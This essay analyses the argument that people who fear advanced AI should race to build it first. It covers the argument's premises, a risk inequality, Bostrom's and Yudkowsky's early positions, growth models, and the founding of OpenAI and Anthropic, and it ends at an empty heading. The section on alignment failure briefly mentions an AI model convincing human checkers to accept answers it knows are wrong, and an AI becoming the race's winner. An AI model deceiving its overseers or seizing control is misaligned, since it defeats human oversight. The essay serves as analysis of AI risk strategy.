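# The argument that AI safety requires going faster

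## The argument and its versions

The preemption argument is that people who think advanced artificial intelligence is dangerous should build it quickly, because otherwise someone less careful will build it first. A few writers on self-improving AI made the argument in the late 1990s. It has since shaped American policy towards China and the founding and strategy of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies. Nate Soares, a critic of both companies, gave a hostile summary of the argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He wrote that their leaders admit a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying that they cannot stop AI development but can "race more safely than the competition".

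The race in question is at the frontier, which means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time and the organisations that build them. Supporters of the argument sort those organisations into a careful actor, usually themselves or their own country, and a careless one. The labels are theirs, and an organisation may not deserve the one it has. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

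1. Someone will build dangerous AI whatever the careful actor does.
2. It matters who builds it first.
3. The careful actor really is safer than its rivals, and will stay safer while it races.
4. Speeding up improves the careful actor's chance of being first.
5. The extra speed does not add more risk than the better chance of a careful winner removes.

The belief that someone will build advanced AI anyway has a long history. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) reasoned that if superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field) is feasible, somebody will probably develop it sooner or later, so humanity will one day have to take the gamble of creating it. Sam Altman's 2015 email proposing the laboratory that became OpenAI started from a similar thought. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) expresses the belief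 with resignation, saying that the company might prefer a transition spread over centuries but has to prepare for the one it expects.

The importance of coming first depends on how much power the winner gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace the case for racing to the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at every cognitive task, would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, for instance by military force. Without that belief, they point out, losing the race is much less frightening, because the losers may eventually catch up and the winner could not dominate all of them together. They are arguing against the view that racing serves a state's own interest. Unlike the preemption argument, that view does not depend on the state claiming to be safer than its rival.

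Being safer is in tension with getting there first, because safety work uses staff, computing power and time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes unsafe development as both faster and easier, so developers willing to abandon safety may get there first. Formal models such as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* include the same trade-off. A careful developer therefore starts at a disadvantage. It can compensate with more money, better researchers or more chips, or it can be less careful, which weakens the reason for wanting it to win.

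Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the dangers of their field, used an analogy in a 2023 essay for Time to illustrate the risk that speed itself adds. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob would. Even if that person is right about Bob, sprinting could still break the ice.

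### What speed is supposed to secure

People who make the argument want different things from speed, and what they have to prove differs accordingly.

Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before weapons built with advanced nanotechnology, because it could help remove that threat. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both dangers in turn. He concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, though "with great care", would keep total risk lowest. A defender of this version has to show that the other danger is grave and close enough to outweigh the risk of AI itself, but need not show that a rival developer exists. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, says more generally that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and tends to raise it if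 the risk from AI is relatively low.

The argument is far more often about beating a rival. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". For this version to hold, the rival must be likely to do something markedly worse with the same technology, and must be close enough behind that it might get there first.

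A third hope is that a careful developer can gain a lead, then slow down near the most dangerous stretch and do safety work while the others catch up. Supporters must show that the lead will be long enough to matter and that the leader will actually use it up. The second condition depends on a promise about future conduct, which simply beating a rival does not require. Current leads are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Given those margins, he called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial". OpenAI reported a similar step on the same day, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher,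 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that.

Some developers want to be at the frontier, though not necessarily first, because it gives them influence and access to powerful systems for research. Amodei calls this influence the "Race to the Top", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. It works through imitation. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose Anthropic because of it and tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then adopt it too. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for research access, findings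 about weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, so researchers who want to make powerful AI safe need powerful AI to study, and perhaps also to do some of the research. Anyone who relies on this version of the argument must show that good practice spreads faster than haste does, or that the research is impossible on systems a step behind. Amodei concedes part of the difficulty. He says the leading company does more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

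In the last version, slowing down creates an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or ideas that allows a sudden jump once development resumes. McAleese lists a hardware overhang among the factors that could make AI more dangerous. Proponents have to show that the stock would accumulate during a slowdown and that a late jump is worse than the same progress made steadily. The argument does not depend on anyone's character, and it would apply even if there were only one developer.

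All five differ from the claim that speed is good because AI's benefits are good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat that claim as a separate supporting argument. If safe AI would cure diseases and raise incomes, then other things being equal it is better to have it sooner. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who thought AI carried no risk could accept the argument from benefits but would have no use for the preemption argument. A person who expected nothing good from AI could still want careful developers to build it first, as the lesser evil. The two arguments often appear in the same speech, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other, but a cure for cancer would not show whether going faster makes a catastrophe less likely.

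### Alignment failure and misuse

The case for racing looks stronger or weaker depending a good deal on which catastrophe a person has in mind. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, while misuse is harm that people do with a system that obeys them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, separates the two by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, such as a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment it is the AI, such as a model that convinces human checkers to accept answers it has the information to recognise as wrong.

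Their definition of misuse covers only harm that goes against the developer's wishes. People who argue for racing usually fear that the developer itself, or the government behind it, will use the system to dominate everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, count that case as misuse, and they point out that catastrophic misuse, including this kind, requires AI that is aligned at least well enough to follow orders.

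The more confident someone is that alignment will work, the more reason they have to care who owns the result and to get there before the wrong owner does. Someone who expects alignment to fail has much less reason to care who gets there first, because a well-meaning developer would lose control of the system just as a malicious one would. Grace rejects the comparison with an arms race for this reason. In an arms race, one side could at least in theory get ahead and win, but with AI, Grace writes, "the winner may be advanced AI itself".

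Haste also does more damage to alignment than to protection against misuse. A developer can guard against outside misuse partly by restricting who may use a finished model and watching what they do with it. Restricting users is little help if the model itself is the problem, and finding out what goals a new model has takes time that developers in a race do not have. Haste weakens security too. Amodei gave protection of the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, as one of the two main reasons for Anthropic's six-week delay. If a careful developer races ahead and a careless one steals its weights, the careless one gets a more advanced model without having to build it.

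Moreover, fear of misuse supports racing only for those who trust themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human can be trusted with the power that controlling such a system would bring. If they are right, the risk of misuse remains even if the careful actor wins.

### A test for speeding up

Whether speeding up makes a catastrophe less likely comes down to a short calculation. Let *q* be the chance that the careful actor is first. Let *c* be the risk of catastrophe if the careful actor is first, and *r* the risk if the careless one is, counting alignment failure and misuse together. The total risk is each of these weighted by how likely it is to apply:

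*qc* + (1 − *q*)*r*

Now suppose the careful actor speeds up. Its chance of being first rises from *q* to *q′*. The hurry also adds something to the risk on each side: *dc* if the careful actor wins, because it had less time, and *dr* if the careless actor wins, because it hurried in response. The new total is *q′*(*c* + *dc*) + (1 − *q′*)(*r* + *dr*). Subtracting the new total from the old one and collecting terms shows that speeding up lowers the risk only if

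(*q′* − *q*)(*r* − *c*) > *q′dc* + (1 − *q′*)*dr*

The left side is the gain from making a careful winner more likely, which equals the improvement in the odds multiplied by the gap in safety between the two actors. The right side is the risk that the speed itself adds, averaged over the possible winners.

Suppose a careful actor has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 30% risk, and a burst of speed raises the careful actor's chance of being first from 40% to 50%. These numbers are invented for illustration. The total risk is 22% before the burst and 20% after it, if speed itself adds no risk. The gain is only two percentage points, even though one actor is three times as dangerous as the other and the careful actor's chance of being first rose by ten points. If hurrying adds two points of risk on each side, the gain disappears. If it adds three, the total rises to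 23%, and the careful actor has made the world more dangerous. If the rival's behaviour does not change at all, the careful actor can add up to four points to its own risk before the gain disappears.

The result also depends heavily on the kind of catastrophe one fears. Someone who fears that nobody can align these systems might put the two risks at 28% and 30%. The same ten-point improvement in the odds then lowers the overall risk by only 0.2 percentage points, which almost any added risk would cancel. Someone who mainly fears a malicious owner might put them at 5% and 30%, and the improvement then lowers the overall risk by 2.5 points.

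Each term depends on questions of fact:

| Term | What it stands for | Questions that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| *q′* − *q* | How much speed improves the odds of being first | Would anyone else build it soon? Do rivals respond by speeding up too? Were the feared rivals in earlier technology races really racing? |
| *r* − *c* | How much safer the careful actor is | Does it stay careful under commercial and political pressure? What could the winner do with a lead? Would a well-meaning winner's AI protect others, or does AI favour attackers? |
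| *dc* | Risk that hurrying adds to the careful actor's own AI | Does extra time actually make AI safer? |
| *dr* | Risk that the careful actor's hurry adds to a rival's AI | How do competitors trade safety for speed when someone pulls ahead? |

The versions of the argument depend on different terms in the inequality. The version about beating a rival depends on *q*. Having a lead to use for safety work is supposed to make *dc* negative by giving the careful actor more time when it needs it, and influence over other developers is supposed to make *dr* negative. In the overhang version, going faster now is supposed to lower both *dc* and *dr*. In the version about a race against another danger, there is no careless actor, *q* becomes the chance that safe AI arrives before the danger does, and *r* becomes the risk of meeting that danger without safe AI.

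A company that runs this test in its own interest is likely to get an answer that favours speed. Gan (2026) explains why in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing laboratories: each keeps the gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard its speed adds. With three equal laboratories, each counts a third of that hazard, so a self-interested laboratory would in effect divide the right-hand side of the test by three. It would also add profit to the left-hand side, which otherwise counts only safety.

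The inequality also compares speeding up with only one alternative, continuing at the present pace. Suppose a speed limit binding all the main developers left the careful actor's chance of being first at 40% and cut the risk on each side by three points. In the invented example, the total risk would fall to 19%, below the 20% that the burst of speed achieves even if going faster adds no risk. Soares does not claim to know whether building the technology is right in such circumstances, but he argues against Anthropic that anyone who builds it because they think they can do so more safely has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances. Lifland argues that the United States should first pause AI research and development and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. It should resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it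 can without losing.

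## Building safe AI before another danger arrives

In the late 1990s, the danger that seemed to call for faster AI was nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, some able to copy themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on self-improving AI, expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that could kill everyone. Before that war started, he wanted to build a seed AI, a program that redesigns itself until it is far more intelligent than people.

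*Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999) quotes and answers a post by Yudkowsky to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He expected war with nanotechnology before 2015 and thought it might come as early as 2003, while his most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020 and his most optimistic was 2006. On those figures AI would arrive too late unless somebody sped it up, and Yudkowsky wrote that he could not afford to be choosy about what kind of superhuman intelligence came first. In den Otter's view, Yudkowsky had the dangers the wrong way round. He considered a superhuman mind much worse than nanotechnology, which he called "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and he proposed leaving for Mars instead.

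Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, aimed to finish the AI in 2010, or preferably 2005. He expected nanotechnology to lead to war because it lacked the built-in limitations that had made nuclear war unlikely, though he admitted that he found the actual course of events hard to picture. He based the target on estimates of when each technology would arrive without intervention or help from the others: about 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI, and 2040 for uploading, the copying of human minds into computers. He thought AI was close enough to overtake nanotechnology and that money could speed it up fairly easily, but that uploading was much too far behind. He planned to release open-source AI tools that made programming cheaper, let an industry grow around them, and use that industry's programmers and computing power to build the seed AI.

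In a March 2000 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (2000) told someone who hoped to prevent a nanotechnological war that the task was hopeless in the long run. He advised delaying the war until at least a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers, making those computers as fast as possible, and getting them to four named researchers, including himself. The technology he feared would therefore also supply the hardware he wanted. He asked for at least 10¹⁷ operations per second, and preferably 10²¹, which he estimated would give him a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed.

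None of the dates proved correct. Nobody has built self-copying nanomachines of the kind he feared, let alone fought a war with them. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ operations per second in the late 2010s using ordinary chips. AI also missed its 2020 date, but it came much closer than nanotechnology did, which reversed the order he had planned for. If the plan had worked, humanity would have taken the whole risk of a rushed superintelligence by 2010 to escape a danger that still had not appeared in 2026.

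### Why the order matters

The argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology does not depend on those dates. Bostrom made it in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, a year before the version described above. He argued that a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the vulnerable period between the first dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defences against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

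Suppose nanotechnology and AI each carry a 20% risk of destroying humanity. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If AI comes first and then removes the other danger completely, the chance is 80%. Rushing to build AI first would therefore be worthwhile as long as AI's own risk stayed below 36%. But if the risk from nanotechnology is only 1%, rushing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.8 percentage points to AI's risk. The amount of added risk that can be justified depends almost entirely on the estimate of the other danger, and the estimate for nanotechnology turned out to be the least accurate one in the argument.

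Bostrom's 2002 paper is also where he named the general policy of differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Defensive acceleration is a later programme built on the same idea. The aim is to change the order in which technologies arrive, and speeding everything up equally does not serve that aim. If a vaccine and an engineered virus both arrive five years sooner, the gap between them stays the same.

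Whether the principle favours faster AI therefore depends on whether AI is classed as a technology to promote or one to slow down. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. Someone who thinks it is the most dangerous technology would use the same principle to argue for slowing it down and speeding up the research that makes it safe. The principle can also support work on alignment while opposing larger models, and it doesn't support a company that speeds up both together.

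### State risk and transition risk

The argument can be extended from nanotechnology, a single danger with a deadline, to all the risk humanity faces each year until it has safe superintelligence. This is a state risk, which builds up for as long as a condition lasts. A transition risk comes from going through a change, and going more slowly does not automatically increase it. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) traces the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which uses the term "step risk", and takes the name "transition risk" from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Reaching safe superintelligence sooner reduces state risk, but it increases transition risk if haste makes the arrival more dangerous.

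Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.2% a year and safe superintelligence would end it. Building it ten years sooner would avoid about two percentage points of risk. Suppose too that the transition to superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction at the slower pace and 13% at the faster one. The total risk is then 11.8% at the slower pace and 13% at the faster one. For the faster pace to be no riskier overall, superintelligence would have to arrive about 17 years sooner instead of ten, or the background risk would have to be about 0.34% a year.

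Yudkowsky's 1999 figures give a very different answer. If his 70% chance of extinction is spread evenly over the sixteen years to 2015, it comes to about 7% a year, and superintelligence arriving ten years sooner would avoid more than half of the total risk. Anyone who believed that could reasonably accept a great deal of haste. The earlier example also assumes that superintelligence ends all the background risk. If it ended only half, arriving ten years sooner would avoid about one percentage point of risk rather than two.

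In Binder's model, as Bostrom later summarised it, the best time to stop waiting is when the chance of a safe transition is growing, in proportional terms, only as fast as the background risk accumulates. If another year of research would raise that chance by 1% of its present value, and the background risk for the year is 0.2%, waiting is better. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. Better safety techniques might then tempt these actors to go ahead sooner, so spreading the techniques would not always reduce the danger.

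### Growth as an escape from danger

Economists have applied the same distinction to technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Let *A* be the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) the yearly risk at that level, and *Ȧ* the speed at which technology advances. The time spent at each level is inversely proportional to the speed, so the cumulative risk is

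∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

Going faster makes every part of this sum smaller. If the sum is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and speeding up temporarily doesn't prevent it. If the sum is finite, speeding up makes catastrophe less likely, even when the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one, because the world spends less time at them. Stopping for good is the worst choice in this model, because any yearly risk above zero eventually leads to catastrophe if it never falls.

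The model needs a reason for technology to eventually become safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is rising wealth. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible planner spends more on safety. Risk therefore rises at first and then falls. The benefit from speed can still be modest. In one of their examples, the yearly risk is 0.1% and rising, and skipping ten years raises the chance of long-run survival from 65% to a little under 66%.

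Their result is much less clear for transition risk. They assume that the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, *ζ*. When *ζ* is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. When *ζ* is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. In their model, a good safety policy can make speed preferable again, partly because they assume that one safety measure can cover several experiments. Monitoring waste water for new diseases works like that, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own.

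The revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". But according to a passage from the paper reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiment.

This does not support an AI race. The 2024 paper limits its basic result to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects risk speeds up together. In one of its examples, dangerous technology accelerates but the means of containing it do not, and the chance of survival falls from a positive number to zero. A race to build AI looks more like that example unless safety work speeds up just as much. The favourable results about wealth also assume that governments respond well to danger. In *Existential Risk and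 Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people are. The preemption argument assumes that this kind of fear exists.

### Counting the people alive now

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts ordinary death as part of the background danger, which makes that danger much larger. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. It assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it, which is how long people could expect to live if they kept the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching gives them a longer life expectancy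 as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

When waiting is possible, the answer depends on how quickly safety improves. Bostrom lets the risk at launch start at *p*₀ and decline at a continuous rate *r*. With *m*₀ as the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ as the rate after it, the best time to launch is

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

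or at once if that comes out below zero. For a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

Waiting is pointless if safety improves slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it improves very fast. When Bostrom adds discounting, a better quality of life after the launch, risk aversion and safety tests, the delays change but usually stay short unless the starting risk is very high. In a more detailed version, safety improves fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. The best course is often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years.

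The short wait in Bostrom's formula comes mostly from the choice of whose lives count. Suppose that only human extinction matters, that the background risk of it is 0.2% a year, and that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Binder's rule then gives a wait of about 22 years and a risk at launch of just under 2%. For the same technology and rate of progress, Bostrom's formula gave a wait of eight months and a risk of 19%. Bostrom writes in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside the analysis of existential risk, and that any overall judgement would have to include other factors.

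The model also assumes a single decision-maker with no competitors. That makes the pause easy to choose in the model, but Bostrom accepts that leading developers now have only short leads over their rivals, which leaves them less time to pause. He says the analysis implies no particular policy. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads it as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

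### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a seed AI, and within a year he was treating the AI's goals as a serious design problem. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses "Friendly" for AI that benefits people and does not harm them. Yudkowsky still wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology because, much like Bostrom, he thought safe AI would do more to reduce the danger of nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would do to reduce the danger of AI. He imagined a friendly superintelligence acting as an operating system for the whole solar system and blocking attacks anywhere. To do this, it would need a decisive advantage over everyone else.

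He now argued that computing power had become more of a problem, because more of it makes AI easier to build but not obviously easier to make friendly. That is a reason against the March 2000 policy of getting the fastest computers possible. He still opposed slowing computing relative to other technologies, because the other dangers would keep coming.

By this point, Yudkowsky saw careless competitors, as well as nanotechnology, as a reason to hurry. He expected the work on friendliness to take less than a tenth of the programming effort, so a careful project would not fall far behind. If its builders supervised the AI's self-improvement in stages, he thought they should move fast enough to give careless projects no significant advantage, and the shorter their lead, the faster they would have to move. He rejected giving up the technology altogether because he saw no way to make everyone comply.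 He warned that people who recoil from every risk can end up choosing a larger one. For example, they might reject a plan with a definite 20% risk in favor of one with a 5% chance of no danger and a 95% chance of a 90% risk, which is an overall risk of 85.5%.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls changing his mind in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw that, to the extent they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been fatal. He had argued carefully for going forward at full speed, acknowledging the risk of a fundamental mistake and giving reasons to tolerate it, but the possibility had never been real to him. He too used to say that a project that stopped to work on safety would lose to one that did not. He came to see that "I was not being graded on a curve", and that even the most careful project in the world could kill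 everyone. He resolved not to proceed until he knew it was safe.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, replied to the post that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so Yudkowsky was unlikely to be first. If somebody else launched it, Legg wrote, "it kills you just the same". Carl Shulman, who later worked at the institute, replied that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival is "not wrong" if the better odds of winning outweigh the worse result of winning that way, but that this reasoning goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way.

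The institute spent the following years on theory, trying to work out how an AI could rewrite itself while keeping its goals. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) describe promoting Friendly AI as the institute's main approach. They thought a treaty restricting AI would be difficult to enforce and warned of an arms race that might be won by whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now calls for an international halt. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call on governments to ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, however, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

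Yudkowsky still thinks AI is no less powerful and no less likely to attract careless builders, but he first stopped believing that a careful builder would be much safer than a careless one. In the terms of the test above, *c* rose until it was close to *r*, so improving the odds that a careful builder wins gains almost nothing. His view of a ban changed more slowly. In 2001 he thought it impossible, in 2010 he and his colleagues thought a treaty would be hard to enforce, and now he demands one. He can prefer a ban without thinking it likely to succeed, and his arithmetic from 2001 shows why. A 5% chance of escape and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk is a foolish choice if the alternative carries a 20% risk, but the better choice if the alternative is almost certain to kill everyone.

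## The premise that someone will build it anyway

While Yudkowsky's institute worked on theory, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, who also feared a careless builder, decided to build advanced AI themselves. They assumed it was coming with or without them, and rivals' reactions to each company give some evidence about whether they were right.

### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails,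 which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Having concluded that AI almost certainly could not be stopped, Altman turned to who should build it first, without asking whether anyone could slow it down or whether a new competitor would speed it up.

Musk particularly feared DeepMind, the London laboratory that Shane Legg co-founded and Google bought in 2014. In February 2016 he wrote that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he thought it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also wrote that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that nobody could build such an AI yet because the key ideas were missing, and three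 years later DeepMind still had not built one. Someone who follows Musk's rule while making the preemption argument will hurry more than the real danger justifies, though the rule may suit a company trying to win customers.

The founders planned safeguards. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", and he wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. But within two years the founders feared one another. In September 2017 Sutskever and his colleague Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship", but that the company structure under negotiation would let Musk become a dictator himself. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, according to the emails in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

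Musk also set up a competitor to OpenAI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. In May, in an email about Twitter's finances, he called purchases of AI chips "necessary" and said that xAI, his new AI company, would pay for them.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. According to Anthropic's 2023 *Core Views*, several of them had worked out scaling laws in 2019, which predict how much a model improves as developers add data and computing power. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model. Before they founded the more cautious company, they had therefore done a great deal to show other developers what was possible.

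In the 2023 document, Anthropic justifies working at the frontier by the need to study powerful models. It argues that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if future models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from experiments on large models. Anthropic admits that this creates a difficult trade-off, because safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, and it kept the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it.

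In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the document, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it never discussed incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and the document did not explain why they would resist or discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls the strategy "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to others.

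### The race to the top

Amodei describes Anthropic's influence on other laboratories as a Race to the Top, in which competition for recruits leads them to copy its good practices. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and Amodei says that "almost without fail" the companies they turned down become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have named it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Customers and the media sometimes exert the same pressure. Published research has a more direct effect, since any company can adopt a safety method once it knows how it works. Published analyses of risk are also supposed to help the public oversee the whole industry.

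Competition for recruits will lead a rival to copy a safety practice only if copying it hurts the rival less than losing the recruits who care about it. Publishing a risk assessment takes little money, but holding back a finished model for months is expensive because customers leave. Such delays are also the kind of practice that matters most in a race. Published safety methods spread most easily when they make a product better, but a better product brings in more money for building the next model. *Core Views* treats the commercial value of safety methods as an advantage because it gives developers a reason to invest in them.

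Amodei does not present this as the plainest form of the preemption argument, and he says it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, so the position that gives Anthropic the most influence also speeds up everyone else the most. In the terms of the earlier test, the spread of good practice lowers *dr*, the risk that the careful actor's speed adds to a rival's AI, while the acceleration raises it. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy as a whole. His evidence about hiring comes from his own experience and does not show which practices rivals would have adopted anyway.

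He does choose the right comparison, because the strategy was supposed to reduce the risk from AI compared with a world without Anthropic. Whether it did depends on what other people would have built in that world, and when.

### The replaceability argument

Weapons scientists used the same reasoning long before AI companies did. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, which a Polish journal published in translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did not do this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses it. Glover observes that a hired killer could say the same, but he finds the excuse very hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences.

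Applied to AI, the excuse combines three claims:

1. The technology will come eventually.
2. It would come at the same date without me.
3. Whoever took my place would be no better than I am.

A person can accept that AI is coming eventually and still think that a particular company brought it forward by years. The preemption argument also requires a careful actor to believe that someone worse would take its place. There is some reason to think this, because if the most cautious researchers are the first to refuse a job, the people who take it will be less cautious on average.

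The claim that a new laboratory won't change the date of AGI fits badly with the preemption argument. If Google would have built AGI in 2035, and a new laboratory overtakes it and builds AGI in 2034, the new laboratory has brought AGI forward by a year. Unless its entry slows Google down, for example by taking away researchers, a newcomer that wins brings the date forward by at least its margin of victory, and by more than that if Google speeds up in response. A laboratory could avoid this by getting ahead and then waiting.

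The shift might be only a few months, but it could still matter under what Glover calls the principle of divisibility: when many small contributions add up to a real harm, each person is responsible for a share of it. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Together they take all the beans, though each can say that he harmed nobody because no villager would notice the loss of a single bean.

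Suppose that five careful laboratories enter the field one after another, that each brings AGI forward by three months, and that a year of extra safety work would have cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. Each laboratory adds half a point of risk, and together they remove fifteen months and add 2.5 points. The gains do not add up in the same way, because only one laboratory can be first. Each later entrant takes part of its chance of winning from the careful laboratories already in the field, and that part does not make a careful winner more likely. The real companies followed something like this pattern. OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk later competed with both.

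Glover also asks what else the scientist would change by refusing. The scientist could do more useful research, influence colleagues, and campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects are what Glover calls spirals, in which each person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same, as when people abandon a failing currency. He admits that these effects don't always defeat the excuse, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospect of work might do more good by taking the job. He also rejects the view that people should avoid taking part in wrongdoing regardless of the consequences, because others may suffer as a result. On his view, whether the excuse works depends on the facts of each case, and a company worth billions is in a very different position from an obscure scientist.

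### How much new laboratories changed the pace

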